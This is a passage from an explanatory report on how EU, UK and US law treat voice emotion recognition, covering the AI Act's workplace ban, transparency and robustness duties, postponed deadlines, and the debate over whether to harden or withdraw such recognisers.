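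Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (2025) interpret the exception narrowly, so it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems to detect burnout or depression among staff. The guidelines also say that the ban doesn't stop a call centre from tracking its customers' emotions. A call centre that analyses both sides of a call would need to keep its employees' voices out of the emotion recogniser.

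Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk where it isn't banned. It also lists AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a successor to Britain's Voice Risk Analysis could be high-risk on both grounds in an EU country. A manipulation detector isn't an emotion recogniser, but it might become high-risk if a benefits office used it to decide claims.

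Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That wording fits adversarial perturbations well, but whether it covers emotional conversion is less clear, because a recogniser that labels a converted voice as calm is labelling the sound correctly. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy.

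Article 50 requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. It also requires providers of software that generates synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Software that doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning is exempt, and the maker of a voice converter might claim this exemption because the words stay the same. That argument would be weak if the change of tone alters the meaning, for example by turning "I'm fine" from a plea into a reassurance.

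In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including resistance to adversarial inputs | 2 December 2027 |
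| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, a European welfare office or contact centre can run a recogniser on callers without being required by this Act to harden it. But data protection law already applies. In 2022, Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software that analysed customers' emotions in recorded calls.

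### Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent ban. Its data protection law gives people safeguards against significant decisions made solely by automated means, including the right to human intervention and the right to contest the result. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warned organisations about emotion analysis technologies and said it had yet to see one that met the legal requirements.

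In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, including voice stress analysers, on staff and job applicants. The law covers tools that judge honesty, so it doesn't apply to an employer who only wants to know whether an employee sounds cheerful. Government employers are also exempt.

### Harden or withdraw?

Some critics think operators shouldn't be defending these systems at all. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, recommended in its 2019 report that regulators ban emotion recognition from important decisions about people's lives. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research.

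They argue that hardening a recogniser doesn't make its labels valid, because the labels still reflect only how a voice sounds to strangers. Hardening could even make matters worse if an employer or benefits office takes a certificate of robustness as proof that the score is true. It also thwarts people who alter their voices to keep their feelings private.

Wong and colleagues supply much of the evidence but do not call for withdrawal. They repeat two earlier critics' advice that developers should "think twice", and they ask researchers to match their data to their stated purpose. They cite work showing that recognisers transfer poorly even between similar collections of acted speech, and a survey of people seeking mental health support in which only 49% favoured the use of tools to predict their risk.

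Clinical developers can reply that their tools predict patients' own questionnaire answers rather than strangers' impressions. Mazur and colleagues justify Kintsugi Voice by citing an estimate that only about 4% of US primary care patients are screened for depression. Withdrawing a moderately accurate tool doesn't help the other 96%, provided that patients with a positive result are referred to a clinician and a negative result doesn't rule out further assessment.

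This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't extend to a contact centre's anger score or a welfare office's stress score, because neither has a comparable outcome to check it against. Even in clinics, the tool's developers need to show that analysing the voice reaches people whom the questionnaire would not, since the questionnaire takes only a few minutes. If it doesn't, a clinic can use the questionnaire instead and avoid having to defend a recogniser.
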